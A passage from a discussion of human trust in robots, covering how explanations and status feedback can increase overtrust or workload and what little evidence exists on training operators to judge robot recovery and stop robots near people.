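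Giving people more information can make overtrust worse. In simulated evacuations, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it gave an explanation, even one with no useful information. In the slalom project, status feedback could increase trust but also added to the operator's workload. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, so designers should test whether a display helps people spot the robot's mistakes.

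There is less evidence on training. Practice taught people to time their orders to a simulated swarm, and experienced participants did better in Jiang and colleagues' tunnels. But those participants had used the simulator for one to five years, and the researchers did not test whether training helps novices. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to let new operators watch their own robot get stuck and recover many times, so that they learn how long it usually needs. They should separately practise stopping it near people, where the right habit is to act at the first sign of danger.
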